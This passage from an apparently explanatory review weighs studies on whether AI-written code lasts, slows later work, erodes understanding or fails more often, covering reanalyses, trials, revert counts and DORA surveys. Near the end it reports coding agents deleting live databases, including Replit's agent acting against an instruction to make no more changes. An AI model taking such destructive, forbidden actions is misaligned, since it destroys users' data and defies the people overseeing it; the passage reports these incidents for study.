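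They also found that a project whose share of AI code was 10 percentage points higher at the end of a month had about 8% higher odds that any given commit in the next month was a correction. The model they describe doesn't adjust for the calendar month, so anything else that raised both the share of AI code and the odds of a correction over the year would produce the same pattern.

### One dataset, 88 analyses

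These studies used different data and methods, so either could explain their disagreement. In their November 2026 reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied the method. They reused the data from *Will It Survive?*, which covers 2,802 pull requests that added 854,139 lines across 215 repositories.

They identified nine choices that every such study has to make:

- how to follow a line through later edits
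- which files to keep
- whether to count lines, blocks of lines or pull requests
- what counts as a change
- how to work out the reason for a change
- whether to compare code across all repositories or only within each one
- how to calculate the uncertainty
- how long to watch
- how to identify who made the change

Then they ran every combination of the main choices their data allowed. This produced 88 analyses, half for the supervised agents and half for Devin. The table shows some of the resulting hazard ratios. A ratio below 1 means developers changed the agent's code later than human code.

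| What the analysis counts | Supervised agents | Devin |
|---|---|---|
| Every line, including third-party and generated code | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Every line, without that code | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Each pull request once | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Each block of consecutive new lines once | 0.83 | 1.56 |
| Every line, compared only within the same repository | 0.81 | 1.06 |

AI code looks remarkably durable in the first row largely because the human code includes many copied and generated lines. Many projects keep copies of other people's libraries in their repositories, along with files that a tool builds automatically, and all the lines in such a file may change at once when the project updates or rebuilds it. About 205,000 of the lines were of this kind, and 96% of them came from human pull requests, mostly in a single file. With these lines included, 46.5% of human lines had changed. Without them and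 a few thousand more generated lines, 25.0% had. A comparison across projects that includes such files mostly measures how often projects rebuild them.

The result for Devin depends on one pull request, which added 36,537 lines to the open-source project pdfme and accounts for 41.7% of all Devin lines in the data. Developers changed only 4.8% of its lines, so it makes Devin's code look durable when every line counts equally. Leaving it out raises the ratio from 0.90 to 1.42. Counting by pull request or block gives more weight to Devin's many small contributions, which developers changed sooner.

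### Why 644,177 lines are not 644,177 pieces of evidence

Even a study that tracks the right lines can present its results with far too much certainty if it treats those lines as independent. One commit in a project called lingo.dev restyled some PHP code to pass an automatic check, and was the first to change 128 lines that Devin had written. A statistical model that treats lines as independent counts that one person's decision as 128 separate signs that Devin's code does not last.

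Clustering by repository corrects this by treating each project, rather than each line, as a separate piece of evidence when calculating uncertainty. For Devin's ratio of 0.90, the interval is 0.88 to 0.91 when the lines are treated as independent, and 0.43 to 1.89 with clustering. The narrower interval would support a confident claim that AI code lasts longer, while the wider one is consistent with developers changing Devin's code less than half as often as human code or almost twice as often.

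This choice affected Devin's results more than any other. Across all repositories, 22 analyses compared its code with human code. When lines were treated as independent, Devin's code changed sooner in 15 analyses and later in 5, with no difference in 2. With clustering, it changed sooner in 3 and later in 1, with no difference in 18. The researchers then shuffled the labels among the pull requests 500 times, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. The shuffled data produced about as many "sooner" results as the real data.

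The method used to track lines also affects the results. Some tools check whether the text at a given line number is still the same, so inserting a line near the top of a file makes everything below it look rewritten. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 36% of the changes this method reported were real. A method that follows each line through moves and renamed files was right 99% of the time.

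### What holds, and what doesn't

The finding for supervised agents held up in nearly all of these checks. In 24 of the 44 analyses of these agents, developers changed the agents' code later than human code. In 19 there was no difference, and in 1 they changed it sooner. That analysis used blocks of lines and the unreliable line-number method. The shuffled data rarely produced so many "later" results, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

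Most of the effect comes from Copilot. Within the 53 repositories that had both Copilot and human code, its ratio was 0.65, with an interval from 0.46 to 0.95. The intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all included 1, and those for Cursor and Claude Code were too wide to be very informative. Only 31 pull requests came from Claude Code. All the code in this dataset dates from before August 2025, so the results describe agents now several generations old. Xia and Miller's data run to May 2026 and also show no overall difference, so the finding is less likely to be specific to the early tools.

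Depending on the method, Devin's code can appear to last longer than human code, just as long, or not as long. Comparing it only with human code in the same repository should be fairest, and all 22 such analyses found no difference once the researchers clustered by repository. But only 31 repositories contained both kinds of code, so the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than about 0.3 times or more than about 3 times the rate of human code. If Devin's code changed twice as fast, the comparison would probably not detect it.

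The reanalysis also re-ran the designs of earlier studies on this one dataset. Popescu and colleagues' design gave similar results for Claude Code and Devin, whose lines had changed more than human lines after three weeks, but not for Codex or Copilot. When code was compared within the same repositories, only Copilot's differed from people's, and it lasted longer. The differences between agents and people in Kraishan's 90-day study of follow-up commits also disappeared after this correction. Much of the apparent difference between agents and people was therefore probably due to differences between projects.

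Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes is less certain. When the reanalysis sorted commits mainly by keywords, the ratio for corrections was 0.68, meaning that the agents' code received fewer fixes. With labels from language models, the ratio was 1.37, close to Xia and Miller's 1.49. Neither of the reanalysis's ratios differed reliably from 1. The keyword result deserves little weight because its labels agreed with human judgement much less often than the language models' labels did. Xia and Miller's own classifier also relied partly on keywords, but it matched hand labels almost perfectly on a sample of 100 commits. Their data also contain about 31,000 AI commits, far more than the reanalysis had, so they could detect a smaller effect. It seems more likely than not that AI code receives somewhat more bug fixes, but the difference is little more than 1 line in 100 over six months.

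### Code can last for bad reasons

Bad code can also last a long time. Suppose the tax rules change and a developer updates three of the shop's four copies of the discount calculation but forgets the one in the mobile app. The three correct copies count as changed, and the forgotten one survives even though it is now wrong. A function that nobody understands may also survive because people are afraid to change it, like the regex whose owner admitted not knowing what it did. Unused code can last for years because nobody has a reason to open the file.

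Early changes can also be a good sign. If customers like the discount codes, the shop will extend the feature, and its code will change much sooner than the code for a feature nobody wanted.

Xia and Miller's results fit more than one of these explanations. AI lines received more bug fixes but less restructuring and fewer changes that added features. The ratios for restructuring and added features were 0.75 and 0.71, although both intervals just reached 1. Developers may restructure code less because it is well designed or because they prefer to work around it, and the data on line changes would look the same either way.

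How soon code is rewritten depends a great deal on where it is in the project. *Will It Survive?* tested whether researchers could predict, at the time of the merge, which files with agent code would change later. Given one file that changed and one that didn't, a model that used the words in the code picked the right one 70% of the time. A simpler model that used only the file's size and how often it had changed in the previous three months was right 78% of the time. Agents also wrote more tests, which made up 35.6% of the supervised agents' lines and 24.1% of the human lines. Developers change tests later than other code, whoever wrote them. Adjusting for such differences between files removed about a quarter of the agents' advantage.

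These comparisons also cover only merged code, and reviewers reject agents' pull requests more often than human ones. The survival figures therefore describe only the AI code that projects chose to keep, and they leave out the time people spent rejecting the rest.

Averages also don't reliably predict what any single team will see. In a project called weave, developers changed 17% of the lines written by supervised agents and 93% of those written by people. In mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human ones. Each comparison includes at most a few hundred agent-written lines, so a single large edit could account for either result.

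## Does AI-assisted code slow down the work that comes after it?

Studies that directly measured later work have found a modest slowdown or no slowdown, but they followed the code for little more than a year at most. Open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor briefly produced more code, but were left with more complicated code that probably slowed them somewhat. In a randomized trial, developers who inherited AI-assisted code extended it about as fast as those who inherited other code, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Experiments on understanding are more concerning, because people tend to know less about code they built with AI, especially when they let the tool do most of the work.

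### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

The study of Cursor adopters that found no clear change in duplication also tracked how much the projects produced. Its latest version compares 806 adopters with 1,380 similar projects on GitHub. The researchers identified adopters by the Cursor configuration files in their repositories. These projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

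A growing project is more likely to try new tools, so the researchers estimated each project's chance of adopting Cursor in a given month from its age and recent activity. They then matched each adopter with the three non-adopters that had the closest chances and the same main programming language. The match was imperfect, as adopters had an average of 1,076 earlier pull requests and the comparison group had 266. A difference-in-differences design allows for such a gap as long as the groups' trends match, and their trends before adoption were similar.

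The researchers counted the commits and the lines of code added in each month from January 2024 to August 2025. They also ran SonarQube, a static analysis tool, to count warnings, measure duplication and score how hard the code is to follow.

Commits rose by 55% in the first month after projects adopted Cursor and by 15% in the second. At the peak, adopters added almost four times as many lines as they would have without Cursor, according to the statistical model. After two months, neither measure was reliably higher. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted, averaging 30% and 42% over the months after adoption.

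Much of this increase came from having more code. In another model that controlled for codebase size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. Many of the warnings were also about minor problems, such as badly named variables, which may annoy the next developer but seldom take long to deal with. In an incomplete sample, new warnings about naming conventions rose from 12 to 33 per project per month, while those about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7. Warnings about outdated functions fell.

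The size of the effect on quality also depends on the statistical method. The main method uses all the data from projects without Cursor to predict what each adopter would have done without it. Two-way fixed effects, an older method, can give wrong estimates when the effect changes over time. The third, by Callaway and Sant'Anna, estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and averages the results.

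| Average change after adoption | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +83% | +54% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | −10% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +42% | +26% | −4% (not significant) |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (not significant) | +2% (not significant) | 0% (not significant) |

The researchers suspect that the third method was too imprecise here because many of the monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects. That is plausible, but they say they can't settle the disagreement. The evidence for the burst of output is therefore stronger than the evidence for the lasting loss of quality.

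### How much of the slowdown comes from debt?

The researchers used a second model to test whether complicated code slows a project down. It relates the lines a project adds in one month to the complexity of its code the month before, controlling for the project's size, earlier output and use of Cursor. A rush before a release could raise complexity and leave the team exhausted, and the slowdown that followed would look as if complexity had caused it. To avoid this error, the model uses only the part of the change in complexity that can be predicted from earlier months' values.

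A project whose complexity rises by 42% adds about 22% fewer lines the next month. The coefficient for complexity is −0.718, with complexity and lines added both in logarithms, so a 42% rise multiplies the lines added by 1.42^−0.718, or about 0.78. The coefficient for warnings is −0.588, so a 30% rise in warnings means about 14% fewer lines. These two estimates come from separate models and probably overlap, because complicated code also triggers warnings.

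In the same model, Cursor multiplies the lines added by about 2.8. If the online shop normally added 1,000 lines a month, it would add about 2,840 with Cursor, or about 2,210 after accounting for the extra complexity. Complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain, which the researchers consider unlikely. In the actual projects, however, output fell by about three quarters, from almost four times the expected level back to normal, so technical debt can explain only part of the fall.

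One sentence in the paper suggests a much stronger effect, stating that doubling complexity reduces output by 64.5% and doubling warnings reduces it by 50.3%. The printed coefficients give about 39% and 33%. The lower figures are probably right, because the paper's estimate of how much complexity would cancel Cursor's gain fits the printed coefficient and not the 64.5%. Some of the text also gives the average rise in complexity as 25%, while the results table has 42%, so these sentences may be left over from an earlier version.

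Lines added are also a crude measure of progress. A team that spends a month simplifying its code may add few lines, and that month would count as slow in the model.

The researchers' other explanation for the fade is that volunteers stopped using Cursor after trying it on the tasks it does best and then running into its limits with debugging or an unfamiliar codebase. A configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, but the researchers assumed that use continued. The gain in output persisted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files. This supports the explanation without proving it, since people are more likely to edit those files in months when they are already busy. Projects dying out doesn't fully explain the fade, because it remained when the researchers counted only months with at least ten commits.

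If the gain faded mainly because developers stopped using the tool, we can learn little about maintenance from it. A company that requires its developers to keep using the tool might see the gain last longer but also build up more technical debt.

### What happens when somebody else takes over the code

A more direct test is to time how long a different developer takes to change AI-assisted code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that did this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The experiment started with a Java web application for finding recipes, which had about 2,500 lines and several deliberate flaws.

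In the first phase, 76 people added a feature that let users search by time. Those who already liked working with AI used it, and the others worked without it. Most people in the AI group used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor. The median completion time was 30.7% shorter for the 39 solutions built with AI than for the 37 built without it, but people weren't randomly assigned to the groups.

In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended its search to cover cost, without using AI. The researchers recorded how long the developers took, how productive they felt, and their test coverage, which is the share of lines that automated tests run. They also measured CodeHealth, a score that falls as a file gains code smells. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates this score.

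| Result of the second phase | Inherited AI-assisted code (40 people) | Inherited other code (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Average perceived productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 37-minute advantage for AI-assisted code has an interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. A second, Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption, found a 76% chance that AI-assisted code by regular AI users speeds up the next developer. With a pessimistic starting assumption, the chance fell to just under 40%, so the data are too limited to settle the question for people who start with different beliefs.

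The trial would probably have detected a large slowdown. To detect a medium one reliably, it needed 128 people in the second phase, but it had 75, which gave it a 57% chance. It can't exclude a delay of 38 minutes on a task that takes 173, or about 22%. Its result is therefore compatible with the slowdown that the Cursor model predicts, although the trial measured time per task and the model uses lines of code per month.

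The recipe search had one messy block, which 72% of the AI users cleaned up, compared with 46% of the others. But when the next developers extended the search, 55% of those with AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of the rest. The developers with AI-assisted code also removed complex functions more often, and the overall scores were nearly equal.

A typical AI-assisted solution was no larger than one written without AI. However, one person using AI added 10,788 lines in the first phase, while nobody working without it added more than 660. About 90% of the 10,788 lines were comments, tests and a styling library, and the solution had one of the best quality scores. Those scores are averages over the code, so they don't reflect the extra upkeep that a larger solution of the same quality needs.

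The more serious limits are in the tasks. The median developer in the second phase added fewer than 100 lines, and one reported that the actual changes took less than five minutes. Each solution also received only one round of changes. In the discount-code example, the pasted copies added half a day of work to every change to the rules, so a test with a single change would capture only the first of those delays. No participant had to work out why a former colleague had made a choice three years earlier.

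Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If some of the others gave up because the code confused them, the completion times don't reflect their difficulty. Participants used tools from late 2024, and Borg and colleagues saw nobody hand the whole task to an agent. Today's agents write better code, but they also write far more of it with less supervision, so their effect on later work could be better or worse.

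### Do people understand the code they built with AI?

Tidy code can still be hard to change if nobody on the team knows how it works. Researchers have begun to call this cognitive debt. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts, defines the term as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their work requires them to understand. The gap tends to show when someone has to change or explain the code. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) applies the term to whole teams, since no single person has ever needed to understand all of a large system. A team needs enough shared knowledge to change the system safely.

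Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the comprehension gap for individuals. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short Java program themselves and another with an AI chat. They also read the description of a third task without solving it. The tasks included calculating grades and invoices. The researchers then planted faults in the code, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. The participants hadn't known about the test beforehand, so they had no reason to study their code more closely than usual.

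| Result of the fault hunt | Code they wrote | Code they made with AI | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time for the hunt | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, adjusted for other factors | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants wrote the program about ten minutes faster with AI but spent about 30 seconds longer searching for faults in it, so it would take about twenty such searches to cancel the time saved. They also missed more of the four faults in each program, an average of 0.8 in the AI-assisted code and 0.46 in their own. One missed fault in an invoice program can easily take more than ten minutes to deal with.

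The difference between self-written and AI-assisted code is only just significant (p = 0.043). Each program was a single function, and participants searched it for faults shortly after writing it. The AI was a mid-sized open model that the researchers ran themselves. Ten participants admitted in interviews that they had checked the AI's code only superficially. One said that the tests had passed and added, "That's a problem for my future self." Participants who copied more of the model's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault.

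Memory explains part of the gap. Participants said they recognised 59% of the faults they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the AI-assisted code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar result for 55 students. Straight after the session, 85% of those who worked without AI could accurately recall a line from their program, compared with 48% of those who used ChatGPT. In a later test, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

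People seem to understand their code less well when they hand over more of the work to AI. Oertel and colleagues summarise an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what their code contained and what it was for. But in another small experiment, GitHub Copilot improved the performance of 15 people working on an existing codebase and left their understanding about the same. A study of 21 people also found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

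### Losing the skill as well as the knowledge

A developer who does not understand a function can read it, but that is harder if she never learned the skills that reading it requires. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI assistance affects this kind of learning. They had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

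Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a maintainer needs most. The AI group was not significantly faster, and some people in it spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so a finding that AI hinders learning runs against its commercial interest.

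Results varied widely with how people used the assistant. The researchers used screen recordings to sort the AI users into six patterns. Those who had the AI do all the coding finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39%. Those who let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. If the method caused this difference, about five more minutes would remove the whole loss. But splitting 26 AI users into six groups leaves very few people in each, and people chose their own approach. The most curious or able developers may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

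Evidence from outside programming also suggests that AI assistance can help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person randomized trial by Contractor and Reyes in which people given access to an assistant later scored higher on a supervised test without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In another set of trials with 1,222 participants, assistance improved immediate results but harmed later unaided work, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

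The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. The researchers suggest that people who use AI alongside practice are more likely to qualify for these contests than those who use it to avoid practising. The pattern among ordinary users could also have arisen because people who were already losing interest turned to AI.

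In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people needed about 2.1 times as long per fault with code they had never seen as with AI-assisted code, and 2.7 times as long as with their own. This may be the most worrying result for maintenance. The comparison isn't perfect, since the unseen programs contained five faults instead of four, but it suggests that even a moderate part in producing code gives people a good deal of understanding of it. A developer who writes prompts and corrects the results keeps most of that understanding. When an agent works alone and a colleague only skims the pull request, the whole team may understand the code little better than a stranger would.

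AI might close that gap by explaining the code when somebody needs it, but there is little evidence that it does. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered four questions about pieces of code, some with AI help and some without. They scored an average of 3.22 with it and 3.23 without. Most people did well either way because the questions were easy, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI helps with code that is hard to understand.

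## Does AI-assisted software fail more often?

The evidence doesn't show that changes written by AI agents are generally more likely to fail than changes written by people. Teams that use more AI do report less stable releases, but a team that merges twice as many changes will have twice as many failures at the same failure rate per change. Nobody seems to have published the most useful comparison, which is how often AI-written and human-written changes of the same kind cause failures for users.

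Articles on this question often confuse review findings, reverts, and incidents. A review finding is a problem that a reviewer flags before the merge, such as new refund code at the online shop that ignores gift cards. If the developer corrects it before merging, it never affects customers. A revert undoes a merged change, for example because the new code slows the checkout page. Teams also revert changes that work perfectly, such as when marketing wants to delay a launch. An incident is a failure that reaches users, such as the checkout not working for an hour.

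### What reviewers find before the merge

The claim that AI code has "1.7 times more issues" comes from CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. Its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report*, published in December 2025, examined 470 open-source pull requests, of which 320 were co-authored by AI and 150 were written by people alone. CodeRabbit classified the problems with its own scheme. According to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*, it found 10.83 problems per AI pull request and 6.45 per human one, a ratio of 1.68.

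The largest gaps were in readability and formatting. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* reports that readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI pull requests, and formatting problems nearly three times as common. Logic and correctness problems, which matter more to users, were about 75% more common.

CodeRabbit counted problems per pull request, so its comparison depends on how long the pull requests were. If the AI ones were 1.7 times as long as the human ones, both groups had the same number of problems per line. That is quite possible, since Claude Code's pull requests were much longer than people's in Popescu and colleagues' data. CodeRabbit's David Loker also admitted that it was hard to check whether a person or AI wrote the code.

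Ashok, in *AI-Assisted Development Is Creating a New Kind of Technical Debt*, credits CodeRabbit's number to a report by another company, LinearB, on 8.1 million pull requests. The number comes from 470 pull requests, and it describes work for reviewers rather than failures in use.

### Which changes developers undo

Reverts are closer to real failures, and in the best comparison of them, the results differ by agent. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, 33,596 opened by agents and 4,027 by people. They came from AIDev, the collection Rahman and colleagues used, and from public projects with more than 100 stars. For each merged pull request, Kraishan identified the file it changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages indicating a revert.

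| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio against people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 1 |
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44 to 0.57) |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11 to 1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93 to 1.31) |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79 to 1.25) |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60 to 1.36) |

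The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Codex's ratio of 0.50 means that its changes had half the odds of being reverted that people's changes had. The intervals for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code include 1, which would mean equal odds. Claude Code's interval is wide, ranging from 40% lower odds than people's to 36% higher.

The combined rate for the five agents is 7.7%, well below the human rate, but this average is misleading because Codex supplied three quarters of their merged pull requests. The combined rate for the other four agents is 13.0%, slightly above the human rate.

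Most of the agents' pull requests came from different projects than the human ones. Kraishan calls the human sample a matched baseline, and it comes only from 810 repositories where agents also worked. But only 9,750 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests came from those repositories, and the revert figures include 17,756 from Codex alone, so they also cover other projects. Projects that rarely undo changes, or whose developers don't mention reverts in commit messages, would lower Codex's rate regardless of its code quality. When Rahman and colleagues compared how long code lasts only within the same repositories, Copilot was the only agent whose code differed reliably from people's. Comparing reverts within the same repositories might also shrink the differences.

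Agents and people also did different work. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, classified the same agents' pull requests by purpose. Documentation made up 12% of them and tests 7%, and neither was among the four most common purposes of the human pull requests. People did more routine upkeep (13%) and made more changes to the build process (10%), which turns source code into a running program. A mistake in documentation seldom forces anyone to undo a change, but a broken build can stop a whole team. Kraishan also suspects that developers choose small, well-specified tasks to hand to agents.

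Reviewers had also filtered the changes before any could be reverted. In Kraishan's data, projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 76% of people's, but only 54% of Devin's and 43% of Copilot's. Copilot's revert rate therefore covers fewer than half of the changes it proposed. Devin's changes had more reverts even after strict selection, which makes its result the more worrying one.

Counting reverts misses bad changes that developers rewrite without calling the rewrite a revert. As Kraishan describes the method, it would also count a commit that undoes somebody else's change to the same file. Frequently changed files would collect more of these false matches, but that can't explain Codex's low revert rate, because the files Codex changed received slightly more follow-up commits than the files people changed.

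Kraishan also concludes that none of the agents needs more follow-up work per line than people do. But the calculation favours large pull requests, because it divides the number of later commits to a single file by the number of lines in the whole pull request. With three follow-up commits, a 50-line pull request scores 6 commits per 100 lines and a 500-line one scores 0.6. Claude Code had the lowest score of any group and by far the longest pull requests, with a median of 495 lines against 52 for people.

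Pham and Ghaleb studied code removal in largely the same data and found that agents' code was removed more often and sooner than people's. Later commits removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added and 4.1% of those that people had added. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for people's. They attribute this to the agents' larger share of documentation and tests, which change often. They also extracted fewer new functions and classes from 33,596 agent pull requests than from 6,618 human ones, so the two groups may not be very comparable. Functions can also be removed for reasons other than failure.

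This evidence comes from public projects and agents from the first half of 2025. A later study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output, and similarly found no rise in the share of changes later reverted. But Liu and colleagues found that AI commits added more correctness problems than they fixed, and Xia and Miller found more bug fixes to AI-written lines. AI code may therefore contain somewhat more small faults without producing more changes bad enough to revert.

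### What Google's surveys mean by instability

The most cited evidence about failures in use comes from DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud that has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) measures the instability of a team's releases by combining two rates. The change fail rate is the share of releases that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. A team that releases 50 versions in a year, rolls back two and rushes out a fix for a third has a change fail rate of 6%. The rework rate is the share of releases that were unplanned and made only because of an incident. The figures come from people's answers about the main application they work on, and DORA doesn't check them against the teams' records.

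| Edition | Finding on stability | Finding on throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7.2% lower for each 25% rise in AI adoption | 1.5% lower |
| 2025 | Lower with more AI adoption, on a different scale | Higher |
| 2026 | No new survey estimate; uses the 2025 result | No new survey estimate |

DORA (2024) estimated from survey answers that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% fall in reported stability. That doesn't mean that 7.2% more releases failed or that AI caused the fall. People often misquote the estimate; LeadDev, for instance, says that every additional 25% of AI usage creates 7.2% more instability. Respondents who used more AI also reported better code, better documentation and faster reviews. DORA's hypothesis was that AI lets people produce more code at once, so each change gets larger, and larger changes are more likely to cause problems. That would explain how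 the code could improve while the releases got worse.

The 2025 edition surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July of that year. This time, throughput, the speed at which changes reach users, rose with AI adoption, but so did instability. The effects are standardized, or measured relative to how much answers vary between respondents. They can't be compared with the 7.2%, so the surveys don't show whether the association with instability got stronger or weaker.

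DORA also changed its measure of AI adoption to combine how much people rely on AI, how much they trust its output, and how often they turn to it when they meet a problem. Since the respondents who reported more failures were partly those who trusted AI most, prejudice against the tools is unlikely to explain the result. But a survey taken at one moment can't rule out that teams under pressure to release quickly both use more AI and make more mistakes.

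DORA found that unstable releases were associated with worse products and more burnout, and that these associations were no weaker among heavier users of AI. This is evidence against the argument that failures matter less if AI also speeds up the repairs.

### What one extra percentage point costs

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the effect an "instability tax" and includes a calculator that estimates its cost. The example company makes 50 releases a year, and 5% of them fail. Each failure causes four hours of downtime, which costs $100,000 an hour, so the company has 2.5 failures and loses $1 million a year. After adopting AI, it makes 56 releases a year and 6% of them fail, which raises the total to 3.36 failures and $1.344 million. InfoQ (2026) reported the $344,000 difference as the downtime cost.

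About $120,000 of that comes from making more releases, since 56 releases with the old failure rate would have cost $1.12 million. The other $224,000 comes from the higher rate. The rise from 5% to 6% is DORA's assumption, not a measurement, and users of the calculator can change it. The example still shows that a small increase in the failure rate and a small increase in the number of releases together produce 34% more failures.

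The same report argues that AI saves developers more time than they lose to instability, because AI's effect on individual effectiveness was larger than its effect on instability. Both effects are shifts in survey scores, not hours, so the comparison doesn't support this. DORA also describes the instability as part of a temporary dip after adoption. That may be right, but instability rose with AI adoption in both the 2024 and 2025 surveys, and 90% of respondents already used AI by the second. Google sells AI coding tools, so its finding of instability is more credible and its reassurance about the future somewhat less credible.

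### Incidents per pull request

The *2026 Benchmark Report* (2026) from Cortex, which sells software that helps companies track their engineering standards, draws on a survey of over 50 engineering leaders and development data from several organisations. In those data, incidents per pull request rose by 23.5% between the third quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Because this figure compares two periods, it can't separate AI-written changes from human ones, or the effect of AI from anything else that happened in between. Cortex also found that each author merged 20% more pull requests and that the change failure rate rose by 30%. If the figures for pull requests and incidents cover the same teams, incidents per author rose by about 48%.

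Another vendor's estimate is ten times as large. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers, reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high AI adoption. Faros describes this as a tripling of the probability that a change causes an incident, but then adds that the figure is a ratio and not a probability, since one pull request can be linked to several incidents and not every incident traces back to a pull request. Incidents can also come from old code, failing hardware or a surge in traffic, and a team that starts recording its incidents more carefully will appear to have more of them.

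The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, so they can't both describe the industry. Both companies sell products to managers who worry about these problems, and neither compares AI-written changes with similar changes written by people. The estimates are reasonable evidence that many teams had more incidents as they adopted AI, but they don't show how many of those incidents AI caused.

Other industry data are more mixed. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reported in the second quarter of 2026 that change failure rates had become more volatile. Many organisations' rates rose or fell by up to three percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. DX thinks that AI amplified this volatility but did not create it. A company at the benchmark could have moved to 1% or 7%, and an average across companies would hide such changes.

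*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) summarises the most recent data, from more than 22 million runs in August 2026 on CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests code. The success rate of builds on teams' main branches, the shared versions of their programs, had risen from a five-year low, and developers were repairing broken builds sooner. The problems that break a build usually never reach users, so the data show that teams catch and fix problems better, but not that users meet fewer of them.

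Companies that produce much more code say they have kept failures under control. The investor Tunguz lists several such claims, including one from NVIDIA that its developers commit three times as much code with flat bug rates. If the rate is per line or per change, NVIDIA now has about three times as many bugs. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify prepared for this problem when its merged changes more than doubled. It reviewed its reliability controls and changed how it tests software and how much capacity it keeps for undoing releases.

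### Agents that deleted live databases

In July 2025 Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software, deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin wrote that he had told the agent to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones. LeadDev lists a similar deletion by an agent at PocketOS. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Gene Kim, who helped found DORA, mentions deleted production data among the problems he has seen or experienced with AI.

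These cases show that an agent with access to live data can destroy it, even against instructions. They are almost no help in estimating how often this happens, because nobody counts how many agents have access to a live database. Journalists are also more likely to report an accident if it involves AI. People delete live databases by mistake too, as a GitLab engineer did in 2017, before coding agents existed, but most such errors never become public.

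The fault that Devin introduced into Firecrawl is better documented because the commit and its repair are both public, but one example can't show whether faults that people introduce last longer.

The database deletion also came from a command the agent ran, not from a fault in code it wrote, so there may be no pull request to review or commit to revert. Counts of flagged problems and reverts would miss such an accident, and an incident count would include it only if the team recorded it. Better code review wouldn't have prevented it. Limiting which commands an agent can run on live systems, and keeping backups it can't reach, would help more.

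## Does AI-written code have more security holes?

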